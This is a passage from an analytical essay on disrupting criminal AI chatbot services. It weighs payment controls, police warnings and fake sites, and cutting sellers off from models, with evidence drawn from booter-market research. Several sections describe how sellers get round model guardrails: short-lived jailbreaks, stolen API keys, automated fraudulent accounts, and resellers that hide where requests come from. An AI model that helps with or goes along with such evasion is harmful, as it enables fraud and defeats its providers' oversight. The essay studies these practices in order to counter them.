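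Bitcoin replaced about half of the PayPal income vDOS lost that month. The operators then tried other card processors, which brought in $18,167 in September. Those companies closed the accounts too, and by June 2016 that income had fallen to $1,700. In the last month on record, vDOS took only Bitcoin and its total income was just over $20,000, down from more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted.

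Most of the customers who had paid by PayPal left. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy followed individual accounts and found that users of ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Bitcoin income still roughly doubled over the year, so much of the increase probably came from new customers who were already comfortable with Bitcoin.

Attacks fell as well, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. Some former customers may have moved to other booters, so the 40 per cent drop measures harm from vDOS, not from the whole trade, though PayPal was also closing other booters' accounts, which made moving harder. Income stayed down for about a year, until the leaked data ends, whereas Vu and colleagues found that attacks recovered within about six weeks of the 2022 seizures. The two results are not directly comparable, because one covers a single business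 and the other covers attacks worldwide, but they suggest that the effects of steady pressure on payments can last longer than those of a raid.

### How criminal model services take money

Criminal model services first took payment in cryptocurrency, and three of the shops that Lin and colleagues found in 2023 used Sellix or BTCPay Server. Outsiders could put pressure only on Sellix, because sellers can host BTCPay Server themselves.

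Sellix hosted its customers' shops and ran its own payment service. It claimed to have served more than 200,000 businesses and processed five million invoices. The security firm Cyble attributed its popularity with criminals to its free plan and lack of entry requirements. Sellix could have closed a chatbot seller's shop as easily as PayPal froze a booter's account.

BTCPay Server is free software that a seller can install on his own machine. Buyers' cryptocurrency goes straight to his wallet, so there is no payment company to complain to. An investigator would have to find the company that hosts the server, or wait until the seller exchanges the cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

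An intermediary helps only if it is willing to act. Police seized Sellix in January 2025, in the operation that closed the crime forums Cracked and Nulled. The Hacker News (2025) describes Sellix as a financial processor that Cracked used, and CyberScoop reports that it let users build shops for illicit goods. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the forums' apparent co-founders also ran two e-commerce platforms for buyers and sellers on both sites. Owners with such ties have a strong incentive to ignore complaints.

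The operation was a rare case of police removing a payment route that criminal model services were known to have used. The two forums also offered AI-based tools, according to *Cybercrime Forums “Cracked” and “Nulled” Taken Down* (Riehle, 2025). Nobody has measured how many chatbot sellers lost a shop or forum, or how much they lost in sales. WormGPT 4 went on sale eight months later, so the operation did not keep all new sellers out.

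NowPayments, which handled payments for the Grok wrapper Kriminal, can refuse customers, and after ThreatDown's report in August 2026 it could no longer claim not to know about this one. If it refused Kriminal, the operators could switch to a rival processor or install BTCPay Server, and buyers would barely notice.

A test purchase is a cheap way to find out how a seller is paid. Karami and colleagues spent less than $140 on booter subscriptions. With chatbots, the purchase is informative even if the seller never delivers, because the payment page shows which processor or wallet the seller uses. Three sellers took Lin and colleagues' money and sent nothing, but the researchers still learned how those sellers were paid.

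A software company can complain to a payment company about pirated copies of its products, and xAI could similarly complain about a service that resells Grok. But nobody owns the brand of an uncensored open-weight model on a rented server. Police or a security firm would have to complain instead, and the payment company would have to act on its own ban on criminal sales.

### Exchanges, stablecoins and sanctions

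Most sellers eventually want money they can spend, and exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars or euros usually have to identify their customers. Coinbase, for example, traced the income of EvilTokens, and police and their partners froze accounts in the operation against LockBit.

Stablecoins offer another way to cut off payments. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar, which makes it convenient for small subscriptions. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze tokens in a particular wallet, while Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. The GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order.

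The Russian exchange Garantex shows both the reach of these measures and their limits. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it, but it kept trading for almost three years. In March 2025 American and European authorities took down its websites, and Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets. A successor called Grinex soon appeared, and the Treasury sanctioned it in August.

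Police have since gone after other parts of the same system. In June 2025 American authorities seized cryptocurrency and 145 domains from BidenCash, a market for stolen card details with more than 117,000 customers, McGrath (2025) reported for Fortune. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026) describes the closure a year later of AudiA6, a site where ransomware criminals cashed out their cryptocurrency. Investigators suspect it of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025.

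That is more than 10,000 times the highest estimate of WormGPT's income. A chatbot seller who earns a few thousand dollars a month is unlikely to justify his own sanction or international investigation. He is affected when an exchange or laundering site he shares with bigger criminals closes, but he can then look for another. Sanctions do more against ransomware because the payer is often a law-abiding company that will not risk breaking them. A fraudster buying a chatbot does not have that worry, so a sanction on the seller would have to work through exchanges and payment processors.

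Chat platforms may be better able to cut off payments to small sellers. Since 2024 Telegram has required bots that sell digital goods to charge in Stars, its own token, which users can buy with a card through Apple's and Google's app stores. Telegram pays sellers in cryptocurrency after a delay, so it holds their recent income, as an acquiring bank does, and can stop the payout. The number of criminal chatbots that charge in Stars is unknown. A seller can avoid Stars by posting a wallet address in the chat and checking payments by hand, but then loses the automatic sales that make a bot useful.

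### Did cryptocurrency remove the weak point?

The spam and booter studies describe sellers who depended on card payments and then lost the ability to accept them. Chatbot sellers mostly never took cards, and PayPal can't take away half their income because they have no PayPal customers. Vu and colleagues credit payment interventions with pushing booters from cards to cryptocurrency, but found that the market was still fairly resilient years later. Karami and colleagues had already warned that payments between criminals are harder to disrupt than payments from ordinary consumers.

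Supporters of payment controls can answer that sellers who rely on cryptocurrency still lose casual buyers, as vDOS clearly did. The effect is probably weaker now, since cryptocurrency has become much easier to buy since 2014 and a determined fraudster will already have some. Which buyers leave also matters more for chatbots than for booters, because a teenager who can't pay for a booter launches no attacks, while many chatbot subscribers would never have defrauded anyone.

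The invented market has 200 fraudsters and 800 dabblers who each pay $50 a month. If difficulty paying drove away half the dabblers, the sellers' monthly income would fall 40 per cent, from $50,000 to $30,000, but the number of victims would not change. The public would benefit only if the lost income led sellers to close and some of the fraudsters then gave up.

Cryptocurrency also removes a protection for buyers. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and banks close accounts that draw too many disputes, so a seller like FraudGPT's, who was accused of taking money and delivering nothing, would soon have lost a card account. Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment. Driving a market onto cryptocurrency therefore makes cheating easier, and by Herley and Florêncio's reasoning, buyers who expect to be cheated will pay every seller less. Closing scammers' payment accounts would instead make the remaining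 sellers look safer. A payment company that acts on complaints from cheated customers would mostly remove the sellers who do the least harm.

Most cryptocurrencies also leave a public record. Lin and colleagues could add up WormGPT's revenue from it, which nobody outside PayPal could have done for a PayPal account. If a buyer sent coins directly from an exchange, the exchange can connect the buyer's name to the seller's wallet, and police can request that information long after the service has closed.

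Sellers can avoid this by asking for Monero, a currency that hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. Some of LockBit's newcomers paid their joining fees that way. But several large exchanges have stopped offering Monero, so it is harder to get than Bitcoin. A seller who insists on it gains privacy but probably loses some customers who only just managed to buy Bitcoin.

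## The case for warning buyers

Payment controls drive away casual buyers only as a side effect, but police can warn buyers directly that the service is illegal and that somebody may be watching. A warning costs little, needs no help from a foreign court or hosting company, and can reach people before they have hurt anyone. Supporters of warnings have in mind a young, curious and careless customer who thinks that the service is legal or that the police ignore it.

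Many booter customers fit that description. The Lizard Stresser customers whom British police visited in 2015 were 19 on average, according to *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023). When Vu and colleagues logged visits to seized booters, only about 2 per cent came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. They interpret this as a sign that typical customers are inexperienced (*Taking Down Booters*, Light Blue Touchpaper). Collier and colleagues add that the trade depends on a shared belief that attacks do little harm and are effectively legal, which a warning can contradict.

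### The British search adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid Google to show a warning advert to people in Britain who searched for booters. Searches that triggered it included "How do I DDoS" (a DDoS is a denial-of-service attack launched from many machines). The advert led to a page about the harm to victims, the penalties, and legal careers in computer security. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) reports that the advert appeared about 12,700 times in January 2018 and drew 517 clicks. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

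Attacks on both British and American targets grew throughout 2017. While the adverts ran, growth stopped in Britain and sped up in America. Collier and colleagues scaled both series to start at 100 in June 2016 and compared their slopes, which appear to be in index points a week.

| Attacks on | Slope, January to December 2017 | Slope while the adverts ran | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
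| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

The American figures stand in for what would have happened in Britain without the adverts. Subtracting the American change from the British one gives

$$(-0.1 - 3.2) - (6.8 - 5.3) = -4.8$$

The United States is a reasonable comparison because British and American booter users share a language and often the same online communities. Britain also receives only about 16 per cent as many attacks as the United States, so a lull in Britain would barely affect the American figures. Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland also kept rising until police took down Webstresser in April 2018.

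Even so, only Britain ran the adverts, so the data can't separate their effect from that of anything else that happened only there. Moneva and Leukfeldt note that the agency was also visiting suspected users at home and running workshops for them. The sentencing of a British teenager over vDOS just before the adverts began can't explain the flat trend. Attacks on Britain fell by 20 per cent for three weeks after it, but a dip at the start of a period makes the trend that follows steeper. Collier and colleagues gave no margin of error for the slopes, and their statistical model doesn't include the adverts among its five interventions.

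Another difficulty is that the records show where victims are, while the adverts reached attackers. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite the records of one booter, in which 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. Suppose that the British share was also about half, and that attacks on Britain would otherwise have grown by three to four points a week. Attacks ordered from abroad would still have added 1.5 to two points a week, so the total could stay flat only if attacks by British users fell by the same amount. That is a larger effect than Collier and colleagues claim, since they think the adverts mainly kept new users out. Either British users order much more than half of the attacks on Britain, or something besides the adverts helped keep the total flat.

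British attacks stayed flat until August 2018, two months after the adverts stopped, then spiked and began to grow again. A researcher quoted by the University of Cambridge said the adverts might not work on people who were already involved. If so, police would have to keep buying them to reach each new group of teenagers, but they could afford to, because six months of adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

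### Seven campaigns in six countries

Dutch police copied the idea in 2021 and tested different wordings. Messages about other players' disapproval, such as "DDoS ruins it for everyone", got the most clicks, but clicks are not evidence that the messages changed anyone's behaviour. Police in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden joined a third campaign that December, which also warned about hacking and software for controlling other people's computers.

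Moneva and Leukfeldt compared attacks on these countries with attacks on similar European countries that ran no adverts, using about two million attacks from the Cambridge decoys. Their method, difference-in-differences, is a more formal version of the British comparison:

$$\log y_{gt} = \alpha_g + \alpha_t + \beta D_{gt} + \varepsilon_{gt}$$

$y_{gt}$ is the number of attacks on country $g$ in week $t$. $\alpha_g$ accounts for lasting differences between countries, and $\alpha_t$ accounts for anything that affected all of them in the same week, such as Christmas. $D_{gt}$ is 1 if a campaign was running in country $g$ in week $t$, $\varepsilon_{gt}$ is random variation, and the campaign's effect is $e^{\beta}-1$. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors and the number of countries in each comparison.

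| Campaign | Country | Change in attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, January to April 2021 | Netherlands | +6% | −24% to +46% |
| Second, August to December 2021 | Netherlands | +30% | +4% to +61% |
| Third, December 2021 to March 2022 | Denmark | −27% | −52% to +12% |
| Third | Finland | +14% | −41% to +121% |
| Third | Norway | −7% | −53% to +81% |
| Third | Portugal | −36% | −55% to −10% |
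| Third | Sweden | +3% | −31% to +55% |

Only two of the seven results are statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Even if the campaigns had no effect, seven independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 30 per cent of the time, so one of the two could easily be chance. Both also have weak baselines. The Dutch increase rests on a short comparison period, which the first campaign may have affected. In Portugal, the week before the campaign was unusually quiet, so a week-by-week analysis put attacks above their starting level for much of the campaign. Norway's campaign ended early when Google suspended the police account for breaking its advertising rules.

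Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the evidence for the adverts is inconclusive, and they suspect that the British finding was not robust. But their test could not have detected an effect like the British one. The British adverts seemed to stop growth, not to cut attacks at once, and a halt in growth takes time to make a difference. If attacks would otherwise grow at a weekly rate $g$ and a campaign holds them flat for $T$ weeks, the average shortfall over the campaign is

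$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-gT}}{gT}$$

With the growth of 1 per cent a week that Collier and colleagues measured, a 15-week campaign would produce an average shortfall of about 7 per cent. Given the standard errors, attacks would have had to fall by about 20 per cent for the most precise of the seven tests to show a significant effect, and by nearly half in Norway and Finland. The European results are therefore evidence against a large and immediate effect, but they are weak evidence on whether adverts slow recruitment, as Collier and colleagues think happened in Britain.

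All the British adverts warned of legal consequences, while some of the Dutch ones appealed to players' sense of fair play. If home visits contributed to the effect in Britain, adverts alone would achieve less elsewhere.

### Banners, letters and home visits

Researchers have tested warnings by setting up decoy computers and showing a legal warning to anyone who broke in. According to Moneva and Leukfeldt's summary of these experiments, the warnings did not reduce the number of break-ins or return visits, although in two experiments intruders stayed for less time. Critics object that many intruders are automated programs, which threats of prosecution can't deter. In an experiment on ordinary internet users, some warnings halved visits to a "barely legal" pornography site. People searching for a booter for the first time are probably more like these users, since they have not yet done anything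 and may be unsure whether it is legal.

Bada and colleagues studied warnings to people whom British police had linked to computer crime. Police had sent some of them a letter telling them to stop or risk prosecution, visited some, and given some a place at a day-long workshop on the law and careers in security. In early 2020 the National Crime Agency forwarded survey invitations to 182 of them, 137 of whom police had approached as Webstresser customers. Twenty-three people took part.

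People contacted by the police rated how often they had done 14 kinds of harmful things online, such as launching denial-of-service attacks, before and after the contact. The average total fell from 6.9 to less than 1, and 14 of the 20 who answered the question about the period after contact reported doing none of these things. People who attended a workshop did no better afterwards than people who received only a visit or letter.

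This is weak evidence that the warnings worked. Seven in eight people did not reply, and those still offending had the most reason not to answer a letter forwarded by the police. There was no comparison group of people the police had not contacted, and a typical respondent had had over a year to grow out of offending. Three respondents named the police contact as a reason for stopping, and seven gave related reasons, such as learning that attacks are illegal or harmful. Six others gave unrelated reasons. One had stopped playing online games, and another said he had quit years before the police arrived.

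Respondents' knowledge of the law changed more clearly. Before the contact, nine of 22 were fairly or very aware of the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law on hacking, and after a visit, 16 of 20 were. About half also thought they were now more likely to be caught, but Bada and colleagues found no sign that the perceived risk or severity of punishment had deterred them. This fits Collier and colleagues' view that the adverts worked less by frightening people than by contradicting the belief that booting is harmless and legal.

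### Fake booters and police on the forums

Around the time of the December 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency tried to undermine buyers' trust in the remaining sites. It set up websites that looked like booters, and anyone who registered received a warning instead of an attack. *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023) announced the operation on 24 March, when officers revealed one of the sites. Several thousand people had used the sites. The agency said that it or the police would contact users in Britain and that it was passing other users' details to foreign police. It refused to say how many sites it ran, so that buyers would wonder whether any given booter was genuine, and Krebs on Security (2023) described one aim as raising paranoia.

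A simple model shows who should worry. Suppose that a month of a working service would leave the buyer better off by $s$ after paying the fee, that the police run a share $f$ of the sites, and that having the police learn his name would cost him the equivalent of $L$. Registering is worth the risk only if

$$(1-f)s > fL, \quad \text{that is,} \quad f < \frac{s}{s+L}$$

A teenager who would get $20 worth of amusement from a site, and would pay $1,000 to keep an officer from his parents' door, has reason to stay away if he thinks more than about 2 per cent of the sites are fake. A fraudster who expects to make $500, and who registers under a false name from a hidden address, might put the loss from landing on a fake site at $50. He has reason to carry on unless he thinks more than about 90 per cent are fake. These amounts are invented, but they show why a few fake sites can deter careless buyers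 without affecting careful ones.

The fake booters attracted attention only briefly. Vu and colleagues estimate that they drew 7,001 visits in two months. Visits peaked at 1,234 on 30 December 2022, about a third as many as the seized and revived booters combined, and the fake sites were mostly inactive about a week later. Police visited only a limited number of the people who had registered.

Police also posted messages where buyers talk. National Crime Agency officers replied to people on HackForums who were asking for criminal tools or attacks. Dutch police entered booters' chat channels, some of them on Telegram, to tell users that officers had seized databases and would follow up. Police also made booters harder to find. Between April and August 2024, the National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 requests to remove them from its search results. Vu and colleagues report that booters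 have almost vanished from search engines, and that searches for them now mostly return news of takedowns and explanations of the law.

Nobody has isolated the effect of any of these measures, because police used them alongside the seizures. Vu and colleagues also mention concerns about entrapment when police run services that look criminal. The Cambridge advert study raises the broader question of who should hold police to account when they use targeted advertising to change people's behaviour.

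### How forum members talk about risk

Vu and colleagues collected 1,704 posts about booters and police action that 714 HackForums members wrote between October 2022 and September 2023. Five years earlier, members had mostly said that British police lacked the skill and staff to catch them. In the newer posts, more members said they feared arrest, and claims that booters were legal or that police ignored them were much less common. Members warned one another about the fake sites. On the seized booters' Telegram channels, weekly messages fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months.

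The researchers concede that few posts expressed these fears. Some of the increase in discussion was a response to the agency's own posts, and HackForums members were already losing interest in booters as they turned to fraud and petty scams. Discussion also changed more than behaviour, since attacks soon recovered from the seizures. People may feel less safe and still buy, or less nervous newcomers may replace those who leave.

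Drug buyers on the dark web have reacted in much the same way. *Like aspirin for arthritis* (Décary-Hétu, Faubert and colleagues, 2023) analysed forum posts that users of drug markets wrote after two police operations. Those users described a minor deterrent effect that depended on circumstances, and most said they had moved to another site or changed their methods. Such posts understate the effect of police action, because people who stop buying drugs online have little reason to keep writing about it. They may also contain some bravado. But drug buyers knew they were breaking the law, so the warnings could do little more than raise their fear of arrest.

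### What the law says about buyers

In Britain, denial-of-service attacks are illegal under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and police have arrested people for buying them. Registering with a booter is not an offence, so police could warn people who signed up to a fake site but could not charge them for that alone. Police tend to prefer warnings anyway, because they believe most booter users are minors.

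Section 3A of the Act makes it an offence to supply a program intending it for use in hacking or a similar crime, or believing such use is likely. Obtaining a program is an offence only if the buyer intends to use it for such a crime or pass it on for that purpose. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 also makes it an offence to possess or supply articles for use in fraud, which can include software.

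Dutch law is similar. One of the Dutch police adverts told readers that carrying out an attack is illegal under the country's Criminal Code. The code also punishes people who sell, acquire or possess a tool designed mainly for such crimes, if they intend it to be used to commit one.

Intent therefore matters a great deal in cases involving criminal model services. A seller who openly advertises help with crime, as WormGPT's developer did, has supplied evidence of intent. A person who subscribes out of curiosity and only asks the chatbot to swear has probably committed no offence. It is also unclear how well laws about obtaining a program apply to a subscriber who only sends messages to someone else's server. A prosecutor would find it easier to rely on what the subscriber asked for and did with the answers.

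This makes it hard to write a warning that is both true and informative. "DDoS attacks are illegal" is short and true, and some of the people who read it don't already know it. "Uncensored chatbots are illegal" would be false, and everyone already knows that using a chatbot to commit fraud is illegal.

### Are chatbot buyers like booter customers?

There is little direct evidence about who buys criminal model services. Hughes and colleagues describe forum newcomers who want to feel like hackers. These newcomers resemble booter customers, and a warning might well deter them. But few of them got anything useful from the tools, so deterring them would spare few victims at first.

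The benefit would come later, as fewer dabblers became criminals. In the invented market of 200 fraudsters and 800 dabblers, suppose that 2 per cent of the dabblers took up fraud each month. That would add 16 fraudsters a month, who would each defraud five people a month. A warning that put off half of the dabblers would stop eight people a month from becoming fraudsters, or 96 a year. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, the same warning would stop fewer than five a year. The real rate is unknown, but the complaints of failed beginners suggest that it is low.

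Buyers of criminal chatbots probably differ from booter users more in motive than in age. When Bada and colleagues asked why people had got involved, 13 said for fun, 12 said it was an interesting challenge, and only two said for money. Sellers of criminal chatbots advertise them for phishing emails and malware, which appeal to people who want to make money. At $50 a month, these chatbots also cost several times as much as a typical booter.

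In the same survey, only 14 of the 23 respondents had thought, before the police contacted them, that knocking a service offline was always illegal, while all 23 had known that using stolen credit cards was. Warnings to booter customers could therefore correct a mistaken belief about the law that would-be fraudsters do not appear to share. A warning to would-be fraudsters can only try to make them more afraid of being caught, and Bada and colleagues did not find that fear to be a deterrent.

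Reaching the right people would also be harder. Somebody who searches for a booter almost certainly wants one, but people search for uncensored AI for many lawful reasons, including erotic role-play. Models with labels like "uncensored" drew more than 22 million downloads in one month of 2026, while the vendors that Group-IB studied had a little over 1,000 users. Even if only one download in 100 represented a separate person searching, the vendors' users would be fewer than one in 200 of the people who saw the advert. Adverts for searches that include a product name such as WormGPT would waste less money, though journalists and students search for those names as well. Search adverts would miss the customers of sellers who operate only on Telegram, where police would have to post in the channels, as they did with booters.

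Fake sites may suit this market better. A police-run chatbot would be cheap to build, and asking it for a phishing email aimed at a named company is much better evidence of intent than filling in a registration form. But if the chatbot answered such requests, the police would be helping criminals, and if it took registrations and never answered, it would look to buyers like another seller who delivers nothing.

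## The case for denying sellers access to models

The case for denying sellers access is that most of them depend on a model they do not own. An AI company that finds a criminal seller among its customers can close the account, and everyone who subscribes to that seller loses the product at once. This does not require persuading buyers, as police warnings do. The company needs no court order and does not have to learn the seller's name. It can also read the requests that pass through its own systems.

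Denying access to models only hurts sellers if they have few suppliers, and they now have more. In 2023, OpenAI alone could have shut down most of the trade. By 2026, investigators had found criminal services using Grok, Mistral's models, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. American, French and Chinese companies would now all have to act, and a seller who loses one supplier can try another.

### When OpenAI retired two models

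The clearest example of a supplier stopping several sellers at once came in January 2024, when OpenAI did so unintentionally by retiring its two Davinci models. The table shows the status in March 2024 of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had sampled.

| What the service relied on | Services | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 or Davinci-003 | WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, DarkGPT | Stopped when OpenAI retired the models |
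| GPT-3.5, through the seller's own website | BadGPT, EscapeGPT | Gone, because the websites had shut down |
| GPT-3.5, through Poe | XXXGPT | Working |
| Jailbreaks | CodeGPT, MakerGPT | Working |
| An open-weight model | FreedomGPT | Working |

The sellers of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT could have switched to one of OpenAI's newer models, but those refused far more requests. The sellers of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT also had little reason to repair their programs, because customers paid for them once and repairs would have earned nothing from existing buyers. DarkGPT charged by the message and lost income every day it was down, yet it was still not working two months later.

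Three services are too few to support a general rule. Retiring the model also forced OpenAI's lawful customers to move to other models, and no company would retire a popular model just to disrupt three small sellers. Still, the episode suggests that an old model with weak guardrails stays useful to criminals for as long as its owner keeps selling it.

### Notices to Poe and FlowGPT

Lin and colleagues also tested how platforms respond to reports of misuse. They reported the malicious chatbots they had found to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the chatbots' names, but FlowGPT did not reply. When the researchers checked again, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe (70 per cent) and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT (86 per cent) were still up.

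The researchers found no clear evidence that their notices caused any of the removals, since people also delete their own chatbots. If FlowGPT ignored the notice, its loss of 14 per cent is a rough estimate of how many such chatbots disappear anyway. At that rate, Poe would have lost about 17 of its 125 without a notice, but it lost 38. The notice would then account for the other 21, or about one in six of Poe's chatbots. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, but the sites may have differed in other ways, such as how often people delete old projects.

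Even on that estimate, Poe left most of the chatbots up after a researcher gave it a list. Platforms may have a commercial reason to be slow to remove them. On FlowGPT, the malicious chatbots averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary ones the researchers picked from the main page.

### Jailbreaks that stop working

An AI company can also strengthen its guardrails, which makes its model less useful even to sellers it hasn't found. From late 2024, the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied complained that new jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many said DeepSeek refused less often than the American models. Others ran open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes. Those models gave worse answers, ran more slowly, and needed powerful hardware.

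Hughes and colleagues are generally critical of the AI industry and concede that this finding may seem counter-intuitive in their paper. They compare guardrails to police campaigns that close one criminal site after another. Together, the closures make it harder to take part and keep the trade from growing, even though each one looks futile. They also say that guardrails cannot deter motivated attackers.

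The researchers' evidence consists of complaints, and nobody has timed how long jailbreaks last. They suggest a better measure, the price of services that get round guardrails for other people. A rise in those prices over several years would be a sign that guardrails were making the work harder. In 2023, one forum seller was charging $1 for a faked nude picture of a real woman. In the first half of 2026, forum members were still preoccupied with jailbreaks, which had become more elaborate.

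One objection is that nobody would pay for WormGPT without guardrails, so every improvement that frustrates a forum member gives him another reason to pay a seller. The seller can spread the cost of finding jailbreaks over all his customers. If a working jailbreak takes $200 worth of effort to find and lasts five days, a month's supply costs $1,200, which is prohibitive for one person. A seller with 200 customers would spend $6 on each, out of a $50 fee. With only 29 customers, the rough estimate for WormGPT 4, he would spend $41 on each and have little left.

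With those invented costs, short-lived jailbreaks drive out small sellers and help any large seller. But there is little sign on the forums that large sellers benefited. Discussion of criminal chatbots did not revive when jailbreaking became harder. Frustrated members mostly seem to have put up with the refusals, used DeepSeek or looked for cheap accounts.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

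In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published in February 2025, the network collected customers' login details that were exposed on public websites. It used those details to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden material. Much of the output was sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

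The network was organised much like the market for criminal chatbots. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold them in several price tiers, and customers used them. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the business depended on. After the court papers became public in January 2025, members speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to blame other members. One sender, who plainly wanted to get a rival service into trouble, claimed that it had more than 3,500 users and was stealing keys.

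In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal cases. The members' quarrels are evidence of alarm in the weeks after the seizure. Microsoft describes them as evidence of a powerful deterrent effect but gives no figures for stolen keys or resold access before and after the seizure. Its later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, says that the seizure cut off the group's revenue, also without giving a number.

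The same summary does give a figure for an older case, that of Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam. It created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals, along with tools for beating the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure, in an action it lists under September 2023, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent, but does not say how long the reduction lasted. In July 2024, a law firm acting for Microsoft announced a second injunction against three defendants in Vietnam who had carried on in breach of the first (Cahill, 2024). The details match Storm-1152, so the group had apparently returned to work within a year.

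Resellers of AI need a steady supply of fraudulent accounts, so a company that makes accounts harder to create raises costs for every reseller, including those it has not identified.

### Banned accounts and their replacements

All three large American AI companies said in 2026 that they were cutting off abusers who reached their models through intermediaries. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* confirmed that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports that Gemini was among them and that Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service. Xanthorox also used other companies' products, so losing Gemini may not have shut it down.

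The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a more organised trade, in which criminals used software that registers accounts automatically, exploits free trials and switches accounts when one reaches its limit or is closed. Forum members studied by Hughes and colleagues also asked for help evading bans, as earlier members had done with social media.

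Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes similar persistence by a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys to attack several victims. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the company banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards in every case in that report. Cancelling one stolen key doesn't prevent the thief from using another.

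OpenAI's complaint concerned commercial rivals. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that, in a February memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of accessing OpenAI's models through third parties that hid where the requests came from. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers.

#### How quickly they return

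Nobody has published a measure of how quickly banned criminals regain access. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on the copying of models. It reports that Chinese AI companies, which cannot buy Claude directly, used resellers who spread requests over many fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Criminal sellers are much smaller than these companies, but they can buy from the same kind of reseller.

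A network like this can survive a great many bans. If it registers $m$ new accounts a day and each lasts $T$ days on average before the company closes it, the number of working accounts settles at

$$N = mT$$

A network that registers 1,000 accounts a day and keeps each for 20 days has 20,000 working accounts. If the AI company learns to find them in two days, the network shrinks to 2,000, but the company still bans 1,000 accounts a day. The number of bans therefore shows how fast people are opening bad accounts, but is a poor measure of how much abuse gets through. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That figure can't show whether resellers were doing better or worse.

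Faster detection also raises the reseller's costs. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, published by Okta, which sells login software, found AI access on sale at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. A $20 monthly subscription sold at 80 per cent off brings in $4, or about 13 cents a day. If a replacement account costs the reseller $2, the price one trader on Exploit pays for a partly used Claude account, an account that lasts 20 days costs him 10 cents a day and he makes a small profit. If it lasts only two days, it costs him $1 a day, and he loses money unless at least eight customers share it.

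Access to models may have become more expensive. SecurityBrief reports that Google found average underground prices for AI accounts had more than doubled in a year. Bans may have contributed by reducing supply, but Google links the increase to a sharp rise in demand. If criminals are buying more accounts at twice the price, the market is growing. Google's researchers also saw thieves start searching the settings files of coding assistants, which can contain access keys in plain text.

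#### Mistaken bans

Mass bans also catch people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic reports that it received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of those appealed. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, nearly 11 per cent. At least 42,000 accounts were therefore banned wrongly in that half-year. If the same share of all 11.4 million bans had been mistakes, the number would be 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, since people with a good case are the most likely to appeal and automated accounts seldom do.

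Anthropic's rules cover much more than crime, so only some of these mistakes come from fighting criminals. The owner of a hijacked account can also lose access when the company blocks the thief.

Closing an account can also deprive police of evidence. Hughes and colleagues point out that police can observe what criminals do on mainstream chatbots because the company holds a record of each request. If a seller moves to a private server, the company no longer records his requests. When the seller is large, a company may sometimes do better to preserve the evidence and call the police before banning him.

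### Models that nobody can withdraw

The main objection to cutting off sellers is that they can switch to open-weight models. OpenAI could retire Davinci-003, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. GPT-J, the 2021 model that WormGPT's developer said he used, is still available.

It is unclear how much quality a seller loses by switching to an open-weight model. Forum members found offline models much worse than mainstream chatbots, but the Russian researchers who studied a leaked service estimated in 2026 that open-weight models perform about as well as closed ones on cybersecurity tasks.

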